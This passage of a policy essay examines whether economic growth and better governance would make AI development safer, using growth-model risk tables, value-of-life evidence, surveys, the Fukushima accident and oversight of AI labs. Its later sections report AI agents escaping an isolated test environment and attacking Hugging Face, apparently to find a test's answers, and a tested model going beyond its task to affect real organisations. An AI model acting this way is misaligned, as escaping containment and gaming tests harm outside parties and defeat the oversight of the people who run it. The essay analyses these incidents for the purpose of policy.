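| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk, because people are already close to the highest utility that consumption can give them.

The largest acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With a γ of 2 and growth of 10%, the largest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer, so they can compensate for a larger risk of death.

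This is a serious problem for the idea that prosperity makes people cautious about AI. Jones's formula, with γ still at 2, gives these limits for richer people:

| Consumption compared with the US today | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.9% | 29% |
| Twice as high | 2.4% | 27% |
| Four times as high | 1.2% | 26% |

If AI offers only more consumption, people who are twice as rich should accept half as much risk. If it also offers longer lives, getting richer hardly changes the maximum risk people should accept, which never falls below 25%. This is because richer people value survival more, which makes them more reluctant to risk a catastrophe but also more willing to take risks for benefits such as a cure for cancer.

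These limits are probably too high if AI can be delayed. Jones points out that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, since the medical benefits would still be there later. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, so they should accept less risk.

### How much is safety worth?

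US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to AI:

1% × $10 million = $100,000

So avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US national income per person, about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is $5,000 to $10,000 a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%.

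How much a society should spend on AI safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, that safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's national income would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the lives of people alive today.

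Jones then ran the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but in a third of the runs it was zero. In the main example, it would also be zero if the spending were a fifth as effective. The case for spending a lot on AI safety therefore depends heavily on whether safety research works, which nobody can yet measure well.

Rivalry makes this problem worse because an American safety programme can remove only part of the danger if much of it comes from Chinese AI. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on safety is 15.8% of national income if safety work can remove up to half of the risk. That falls to 5.9% if it can remove at most a fifth, and the remaining risk is then 0.93%. If it can remove only a tenth, the best amount is zero.

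Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a planner would pay a great deal for AI safety. If some risk of extinction remained, the planner would often choose not to build AI that can do all human work. But they doubt that humanity will behave like a cautious planner. The decision may fall to a few heads of AI companies, whose past success suggests that they are more willing to take risks than most people, and who may feel that competition leaves them no choice. Growiec and Prettner add that the inverted U could fail completely if an AI system takes control before anyone understands the side effects of the growth it produces, because the system may never shift resources to safety, however rich the world becomes.

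Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) studied how quickly society should adopt a technology with large benefits and large costs. As Jones summarises their work, delaying adoption can be best if the costs are irreversible. If the damage is reversible, people can adopt the technology now and correct their mistakes later, but extinction is irreversible. A planner who waits gives up only some benefits in the meantime, while a country in a race could also lose its lead.

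### When nobody chooses for everyone

A model with a single planner leaves out countries' fear of one another. A planner who cared about everyone's survival would never have built thousands of nuclear weapons, but countries built them out of that fear and didn't stop when they became rich.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged part of this problem in 2019. Protection from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, whoever pays, so countries are likely to spend too little on it. He defended the model as a description of the best that perfect institutions could achieve with an impatient public. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse the benefits of growth, but they argue that slower growth would be safer only if the policy failure were severe and lasting.

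Growth could partly make up for countries ignoring the harm a catastrophe would do to others. In the planner's formula, a country that counted only a quarter of the harm would accept four times the hazard it would accept if it counted all of it. With a γ of 2, the hazard would fall back to that lower level once the country's consumption had quadrupled.

But growth does much less to prevent a race driven by fear. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government builds a superintelligence because it prefers a 10% risk of losing control to a 20% risk that China will build one. If Americans become richer and value their survival twice as much, both outcomes become twice as bad. The government still prefers the smaller risk, so it still builds. And although each person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, stopping doesn't remove that risk if a rival would then create the same one.

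Prosperity helps more when rivals are racing for wealth than when they are afraid of losing their independence. Suppose that winning would double a country's consumption, losing would halve it, and γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 2. At today's American level of consumption, people should accept up to a 23% risk of extinction to win rather than lose. If they were four times as rich, which would take 70 years at 2% growth a year, they should accept only about 5%. Independence, unlike extra consumption, doesn't become less valuable as people get richer.

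*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, an early draft) models growth and competition together. If racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop racing. But the outcome is often worse than a planner would choose, and the competitors may invest too little in safety before they stop. They do better when they trust one another more, or when one is far enough ahead to be careful and still win.

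## Do richer countries behave more cautiously, and would the effect come in time?

Richer countries spend more to prevent a death than poorer ones do, but most estimates suggest they don't give up a larger share of their income for it. That is a problem for the growth models, in which people eventually become rich enough to prefer safety to faster progress. Survey evidence is mixed on whether wealth makes people warier of AI. Even if it does, ordinary growth would take decades to make much difference.

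### What people pay to avoid a risk of death

Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys or from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. The income elasticity of this value is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, people with twice the income pay twice as much for the same cut in risk, so they spend the same share of their income on it.

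The largest review of this evidence is the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, which gathers more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. The average value is about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $8.5 million in the United States. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to assume an elasticity of 1, and to test their results with 0.5 in rich countries and 1.5 in poorer ones. Factors other than income also matter, since the value for the European Union is $8.4 million, almost the same as the American one, although Americans are considerably richer.

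Other reviews also find lower elasticities in rich countries. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) used 953 wage-based estimates from 68 studies and put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys instead of wages and found about 0.55 in rich countries and 1 in poorer ones.

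The growth models assume a much stronger effect. In their formula, the elasticity equals γ plus one divided by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With the American value of 6, a γ of 2 gives an elasticity of about 2.2. The table shows what happens when income doubles:

| Basis | Elasticity | Value of a statistical life | Share of income people would pay for the same cut in risk |
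|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys in affluent countries | 0.55 | 1.5 times as high | Falls by 27% |
| OECD recommendation | 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
| Growth model with γ = 2 | About 2.2 at first | 4.3 times as high | Rises by 117% |

The share of income people would give up for safety matters more than the dollar amount, because slowing AI also costs a share of income. A country twice as rich as another gives up twice as many dollars when it forgoes a year of 2% growth. If its citizens would also pay twice as many dollars for safety, the two countries would make the same choice.

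An elasticity of 1 implies a γ of about 0.8, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model a γ below 1 makes a catastrophe eventually certain. Yet evidence on how people work, save and invest puts γ above 1. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that most of the elasticity studies compare people with different incomes at the same time, whereas the growth models are about whole societies getting richer. Viscusi and Masterman cite work by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who followed changes in workers' incomes over time and found elasticities of 1.5 to 1.7, which would be enough for the share to rise.

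The data are also poor. In Viscusi and Masterman's sample, the average estimate from outside the United States is $15.6 million, higher than the American average of $13.0 million, even though incomes outside the United States are lower. Viscusi and Masterman think researchers elsewhere tend to publish results that look like American ones. The usual estimates therefore don't show that growth makes societies more careful, though it may.

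### Pollution as a precedent

The idea that risk rises and then falls with income comes from research on pollution. *Environmental Kuznets curve and green regulation* (Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2025) found that, across about 190 countries between 1989 and 2022, carbon dioxide emissions rose with income up to about $25,000 per person. Carbon dioxide is a better precedent for AI than smoke or dirty water, because most of the harm from a country's emissions falls on other countries.

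Estimates of the turning point range from under $5,000 per person to more than $40,000, though, and some pollutants may not have one. Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson, in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, reanalyzed data on air pollution in cities around the world, varying the equations, the control variables, and the places and years included. Their results changed so much that they found little support for an inverted U.

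Countries don't always have to become rich before they clean up their environment. Stern's *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* points out that developing countries are tackling environmental problems, sometimes with standards borrowed from rich countries. If the same is true of AI, safety rules could spread much faster than wealth.

A country can also survive a period of heavy pollution and clean its rivers afterwards, but nobody could recover from losing control of a superintelligence. A later fall in the risk would not help if that had already happened.

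### Are people in rich countries more worried about AI?

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports nationally representative surveys by the Pew Research Center in 25 countries. Half of Americans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, but so did 48% of Brazilians. The figure was 19% in India and only 16% in South Korea, which is much richer than India. The median was 36% across the 16 high-income countries and 31% across the nine middle-income ones, a small difference given how much countries vary within each group.

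Income was much more closely related to awareness. The correlation between a country's income per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81. But awareness doesn't necessarily bring caution. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* found that in many countries the best-informed people tend to be more enthusiastic. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

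Two other surveys show a larger gap between rich and poor countries. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found that 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. The gap remained after they allowed for age and education. According to Stanford HAI, the survey reached 48,340 people in 47 countries, but it was conducted online and over-represented educated city-dwellers in some emerging economies. Economics Observatory, a British research website, compared countries' incomes with Ipsos polling. In every country with an income below $36,000 per person, people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. Most of the sceptical countries were richer, although Singapore was rich and optimistic.

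Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were more likely than their poorer neighbours to trust and accept AI, which suggests that wealth itself doesn't make people wary. The difference in wariness between countries may have more to do with jobs. Economics Observatory suggests that workers in rich countries fear being replaced, while people in poorer ones see a chance to modernise. Someone who worries about losing an office job to AI isn't necessarily worried about human extinction, and might be satisfied with retraining or higher benefits.

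Concern can also change much faster than income. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Incomes didn't grow nearly enough in five years to explain that. Americans are among the most worried in the world about AI, but the United States also invests the most in it, so public concern has not yet made the country as a whole cautious.

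### Does prosperity calm rivalry?

Prosperity might still reduce the danger by giving rivals less reason to fight. A country that trades heavily with another loses income if the two go to war. Conquest is also less profitable than it was when economies were agricultural, because more wealth now comes from skills and companies and less from land.

In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that between 1950 and 1985, pairs of countries whose economies depended more on trade with each other had fewer military disputes. For the years 1870 to 1938, Katherine Barbieri found in *Economic Interdependence* (1996) that close economic ties made disputes more likely. It is hard to tell cause from effect in either period, because countries that expect to fight may stop trading first.

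The economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008) that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. General prosperity could therefore weaken the restraint that trade between the United States and China provides, by expanding their trade with other countries.

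Wealth also pays for weapons. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argues that development makes neighbours less likely to fight over territory but lets states send forces further from home. China's income per person has grown more than fivefold since 2000, after inflation, while its rivalry with the United States has become much more intense. That growth has paid for China's navy, missiles and AI industry, and American fear of China comes largely from it.

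The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while both sides expect it to continue. A country that depends on a rival for something vital, and expects to lose it, has a reason to act before its stocks run out. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the American government cut off supplies in the summer of 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

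### When trade becomes a weapon

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how a state can use its position in a trading network to cut others off. The United States does this with advanced chips, and China with rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the powerful magnets inside electric motors, missiles and fighter jets. China mines about 70% of the world's supply and refines about 90%.

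In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks Ford closed a factory in Chicago for several days because it lacked magnets. In July the American government said Nvidia could resume selling its H20 AI chip to China. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked that decision to the talks over magnets. China had used a trade tie to get more computing power, so in this case trade helped its AI developers go faster.

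China went further in October, announcing controls on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. When he met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

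The truce is some evidence that mutual dependence restrains rivals, because each side backed down once it saw how much the other could hurt it. But the episode also gave both governments a reason to become less dependent. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and China is trying to make its own advanced chips. If both succeed, each will have less to lose from a confrontation.

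### Wealth also pays for computing power

The most serious objection to relying on prosperity is that it speeds up the technology it is supposed to make safe. A richer country can hire more safety researchers, but it can also build more data centres. Stanford HAI reports a strong positive correlation between a country's income per person and its use of AI. More customers give AI companies more money and more reason to build better systems.

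In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about losing control of AI, argued that slower growth is safer. (FAI means "friendly AI", a system that reliably pursues good aims.) He thought safety depended on a long chain of insights, each building on the one before, so extra researchers couldn't do much to speed it up. Building a powerful but unsafe system, he argued, is easier to split among many people and benefits more from computing power, so growth would help the dangerous work more. He wasn't proposing deliberately slowing the economy, which he thought would have little effect and carry risks of its own.

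Another participant in the discussion below the essay gave a numerical example. Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and researchers currently do 10 units a year on unsafe AI and one on safe AI. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35.

By then, safety researchers have done about 100 units of work in either case. Faster growth has brought the danger and the work on solutions forward together, which is why some people think growth makes little difference to the risk. In this example, faster growth does harm only if safety also needs time that money can't replace. Insights that build on one another might need such time, as might persuading people that there is a problem or negotiating a treaty.

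The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including education, science and better government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. A faster-growing world would therefore suffer fewer wars before reaching any given level of technology. He also thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on too many uncertain assumptions, and that even if they were all correct, slightly faster growth would do very little harm. Yudkowsky answered that almost any prediction looks unlikely if someone breaks it into enough steps.

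Aschenbrenner goes further than Christiano and argues that stagnation is the greater danger, because it prolongs exposure to existing risks. He points to smallpox, which people eradicated with the help of new technology and growing wealth. But this argument doesn't apply to the risk from superintelligence, which people won't face unless someone builds it.

How an economy grows may matter more than how fast. Another participant in the 2013 discussion observed that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research on technologies with military uses. That would be the worst combination for AI safety, because people would have less of the wealth that makes them careful while more money went into the race. Growth from better housing or health care in peacetime would do much less to speed up AI development.

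### What eighteen months of growth would buy

Suppose the dangerous period lasts 18 months, as it does when companies race in Gan's model. At today's typical growth rate of about 2% a year, income would rise by 3% in that time. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, income would rise by 48%. The table shows how much more people would then pay for the same small cut in their risk of death. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

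| Growth per year | Rise in income | Rise in willingness to pay, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Growth model with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 7% |
| 30% | 48% | 22% | 48% | 132% |

At 2% growth and an elasticity of 1, someone who would pay $10,000 for a safety measure today would pay $10,300 at the end of the period. No government would change its AI policy for an increase that small. At 30% growth the person would pay $14,800, but caution would also cost much more. If pausing AI for a month cut growth from an annual rate of 30% to 2% during that month, it would cost about 2% of income. At ordinary growth rates, a month with no growth at all costs less than 0.2% of income.

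Most of the increase would also come too late. People would be 48% richer only at the end of the 18 months, after companies had taken many of the riskiest steps. Wages and taxes might take even longer to reflect the new wealth, and a legislature could easily spend all 18 months debating one bill.

Even the most favourable figure in the table is small compared with the effect of competition. In the growth model with a γ of 2, 30% growth would raise the share of income that people would pay for safety by 56%. In Gan's model, racing companies accept a month's delay only if it removes at least 8.3% of the hazard. If they cared 56% more about survival relative to money, that threshold would fall to about 5.3%, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

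People might become careful sooner if they expected to be rich soon, because they would have a better future to lose in a catastrophe. But the same expectation would make them more eager to reach that future, especially if they thought AI would cure diseases they already had. If there is no boom and incomes grow by 2% a year, they will take 35 years to double. Prosperity could then change attitudes in time only if dangerous AI is still decades away, or if something else delays it.

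## Do better-governed countries handle dangerous technology more safely?

A government can replace a bad regulator within a couple of years, so if dangerous AI is close, better governance is more likely than prosperity to come in time. Well-governed countries lose fewer people to natural disasters. But preparedness scores did not predict well how countries would cope with COVID-19, and Japan, a rich and generally well-run country, had a nuclear accident at Fukushima that its regulator could have prevented. Governments have begun to learn what goes wrong inside the leading AI companies, but they have little power to prevent it.

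### How to measure good government

The best-known ratings are the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover more than 200 countries and territories. They have six parts: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law, and control of corruption. The Bank estimates each part by combining experts' ratings with surveys of firms and households, rather than by observing it directly.

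The ratings may therefore partly measure wealth. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in 2007 that experts and business people tend to think well of a government when the economy is doing well. Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack found in 2010 that the six parts of the ratings are so closely correlated that they may all reflect one broad impression of a country.

For AI, though, it helps to separate capacity from accountability. Government effectiveness mostly measures capacity, or a state's ability to make sensible decisions and carry them out. Voice and accountability measures whether the public can criticise and replace its leaders. China scores above the world average on effectiveness and near the bottom on accountability. A state like that can inspect any AI company it likes, but its leaders don't have to tell anyone what they find. In an accountable state with little capacity, voters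 may demand safe AI from officials who don't know how to test for it.

### Deaths in natural disasters

Natural disasters are a useful test because governments can't control how many earthquakes occur. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared annual deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had about as many disasters as poorer ones, but fewer deaths from them. In a country of 100 million people, a rise in income per person from $2,000 to $14,000 was associated with about 764 fewer deaths a year. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012) cites other research linking low corruption and low inequality to fewer casualties.

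Good governance could make dangerous technology safer, because safety rules such as building codes don't protect people if inspectors take bribes. But comparisons between countries can't cleanly separate the effect of governance from that of wealth, because most rich countries also have good institutions, which may have helped them become rich.

Accountability to voters can also give politicians too little reason to prepare for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward politicians for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. If voters don't reward preparation for familiar disasters such as floods, they are unlikely to reward preparation for a loss of control over AI, which they have never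 seen.

### Preparedness and trust in the pandemic

The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which rated how well countries could handle an epidemic, ranked the United States first and Britain second. But by the end of September 2021, about 700,000 Americans had died of COVID-19.

The United States was not an exception. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) studied infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It first adjusted for conditions that governments can't change quickly, including income and population density, as well as age for the death rate among infected people. It then checked whether the remaining differences were related to 12 preparedness indices, seven measures of health-care capacity, and ten other social and political conditions.

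The preparedness indices had no meaningful relationship with infections or with the death rate among the infected. Countries with more trust and less corruption had fewer infections. If the relationships are causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections, and doing the same for people's trust in one another would have prevented 40.3%.

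Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for income, so this is better evidence than the disaster data on whether governance matters apart from wealth. But they describe the study as exploratory, and they tested so many possible explanations that a few could look important by chance. They also couldn't explain most of the variation in infections. The largest effect came from trust between people, which governments can influence but don't control. Bollyky and colleagues also tested government effectiveness and electoral democracy, but neither is among the factors they single out.

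The result on preparedness may also be partly due to incomplete records. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries had more complete data, so countries with weak health systems can look safer than they were. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for this, but with modelled estimates. In an earlier paper, Ledesma and other researchers adjusted for under-reporting and age differently and found that better-prepared countries did have fewer excess deaths.

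So preparation may have helped, but much less reliably than one would hope from the index. The American government had pandemic plans and laboratories but struggled to get people to follow its advice. A count of each country's AI laws, institutes and safety plans could mislead in the same way.

### A captured regulator at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which was prepared for waves of about six metres. Three reactors melted down and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. It did not build a higher wall, and it gave the regulator that estimate only four days before the accident.

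Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Economists call this regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Poverty can't explain the accident, because Japan was one of the world's richest countries. The World Bank's ratings wouldn't have given much warning either, since Japan scored well on both government effectiveness and regulatory quality. A national average can hide one bad agency, and the safety of a dangerous technology may depend entirely on that agency.

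The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's centre than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator, but it shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground. Weak regulation left safety to each company's judgement, and Tohoku Electric judged well. Some AI companies may also judge well, but in a race a less careful company can be the first to develop the technology.

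Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one in 2012, which shows how fast governance can improve once a government wants it to, but the government wanted this only after a meltdown.

### What can governments see inside AI companies?

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. Britain started its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Congress gave the American equivalent, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million for 2024, a tiny sum next to private investment in American AI. Neither institute began with the power to demand a model from a company or block its release. In China, regulators must approve chatbots before the public can use them, but they have focused more on political content than on loss of control.

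The British institute can find serious problems when companies cooperate, but it can also make dangerous mistakes itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 attempts, it went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings in August. It had made the incident possible by leaving the internet connection open, which is no longer its standard practice.

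Much of the closest inspection comes from METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because they trusted Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the main reason for considering the risk low will no longer hold once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

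Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

In a later and much deeper investigation, METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern in a race, but it means competition also limits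 what the public can learn about the danger.

### Who can make a company change course?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, as some countries do with bank supervisors, and has named METR as a candidate. But METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

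The bank comparison favours Gyges on authority, because a bank supervisor who finds a problem has the backing of a government. Independence involves a harder trade-off. The people who understand frontier AI well enough to inspect it mostly know one another, but inspectors hired only from outside the industry might miss the problem.

AI companies also help to write the rules. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that seemed to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's AI system. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better, but pointed out that it had also argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law than the one that passed. In a captured system, companies don't usually lobby for strict rules. Still, lawmakers who depend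 on the industry for expertise will find it hard to tell which of its suggestions protect the public.

California has gone furthest in using government power against a frontier AI developer. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance.

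According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta's office had served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, which METR and the British institute have no power to issue.

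OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. A spokesperson said the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The penalties may not deter a company as large as OpenAI. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, and it could also make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct. Bonta also wants a court order requiring the company to change its practices, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

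But the suit came four months after the attack. Courts work well for harms that a company can repair or pay for, like this one. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, and they were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A lawsuit is no help against an AI system that people can't shut down. To prevent that, a government would need inspectors with as much access as a subpoena gives and the power to stop a test or release before anything went wrong, and the United States has no such inspectors.

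### Should society prepare to absorb the damage?

If governments can't reliably prevent AI accidents, they could try to make them less harmful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for serious reform of institutions and for more resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They say resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and "must become central". Power companies that can run their grids by hand and hospitals that keep offline copies of their records are more resilient to hacking.

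Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take longer to change. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available. If so, making one company's models safe won't be enough, because others will have unsafe models.

An important advantage of resilience in a race is that a country can build it without anyone's permission. Securing its own hospitals and power grid protects them from careless AI, whether Chinese or American. It also doesn't slow the country's AI progress, so even a government determined to win has little reason to refuse.

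Critics think this approach underestimates what AI could become. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens argues that the essay's view is popular partly because people want it to be true, and that governance and work on controlling AI are more urgent than it suggests. Resilience is a particular concern because recovery requires people to still be in charge after the first failure. Backups help after an attack that ends, but a superintelligence that didn't want people to recover could attack the backups too.

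Resilience is more useful if smaller failures come first. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but people stopped it, and OpenAI then tightened its test environments. A long series of such incidents would give society time to adapt. Better defences would also make it harder for an AI system to escape, since it would have to break into computers, get money or deceive people like any other attacker. Resilience is much less useful if AI systems go from causing such incidents to being unstoppable within a few months.

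The evidence on whether AI can do AI research is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and conclude that AI can't yet do open-ended AI research. METR's finding about the early warning threshold is less reassuring. Both could be right, because AI can speed up human researchers a great deal before it can replace them. But faster research by humans would also give institutions less time to adapt, so METR's finding is a reason not to rely on resilience alone.

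### A capable state can also race better

The main objection to relying on governance is that the abilities that help a state control a technology also help it race. A competent government can approve power plants quickly, recruit the best scientists and keep a secret. The Manhattan Project was an American administrative success, but it also shows how a race can weaken accountability. The government hid the bomb from most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. The Soviet Union, whose leaders did not answer to voters, also ran a large secret weapons programme.

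A country's confidence in its own safety rules can give it another reason to hurry. In Tan's example, a country gains 170 by going first if it sees a 20% risk of disaster in its own system and a 30% risk in its rival's. If better regulation cut the risk in its own system to 5%, the country would gain 335, almost twice as much.

Hurrying to deploy a system isn't necessarily bad if the country has cut the risk from 20% to 5%. But if the country only believes it has cut the risk, it hurries to deploy a system that is as dangerous as before. A regulator that reassures everyone but can't detect danger is therefore worse than no regulator, so it matters a lot whether methods like Anthropic's would reveal a higher risk.

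Even a real improvement at home leaves the rival's risk untouched. Suppose the United States and China each build a superintelligence, and a loss of control in either country would be a catastrophe for both. With invented numbers, and assuming the two risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is:

| | China's risk is 10% | China's risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| US risk is 10% | 19% | 12% |
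| US risk is 2% | 12% | 4% |

If the United States cut its own risk from 10% to 2%, the combined risk would fall from 19% to 12%. That large reduction would be worthwhile whatever China did, but nearly all of the remaining risk would come from China, where American regulators have no authority. China would face the same problem if it were the more careful country, and it may have more reason to worry because American companies have the most capable models.

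## Can one country reduce the risk alone?

A country can make its own AI safer without anyone's agreement, but it can't slow down for long while a rival keeps going. In one model, a leader that is six months ahead could stop for about a year before the follower caught up. A year of safety research could prevent much of the danger, but only if the follower's AI didn't cause a catastrophe later. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China hope to make that pause longer. The United States already has a lead, but no rule requires its companies to use it for safety.

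### What the law requires today

No law in the United States, the European Union or China limits how fast a company can make AI more capable. Existing rules mostly cover what companies must disclose or test and when they need permission to offer a system to the public.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar transparency laws, according to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The federal government can ask to test a model before release, but the company can refuse.

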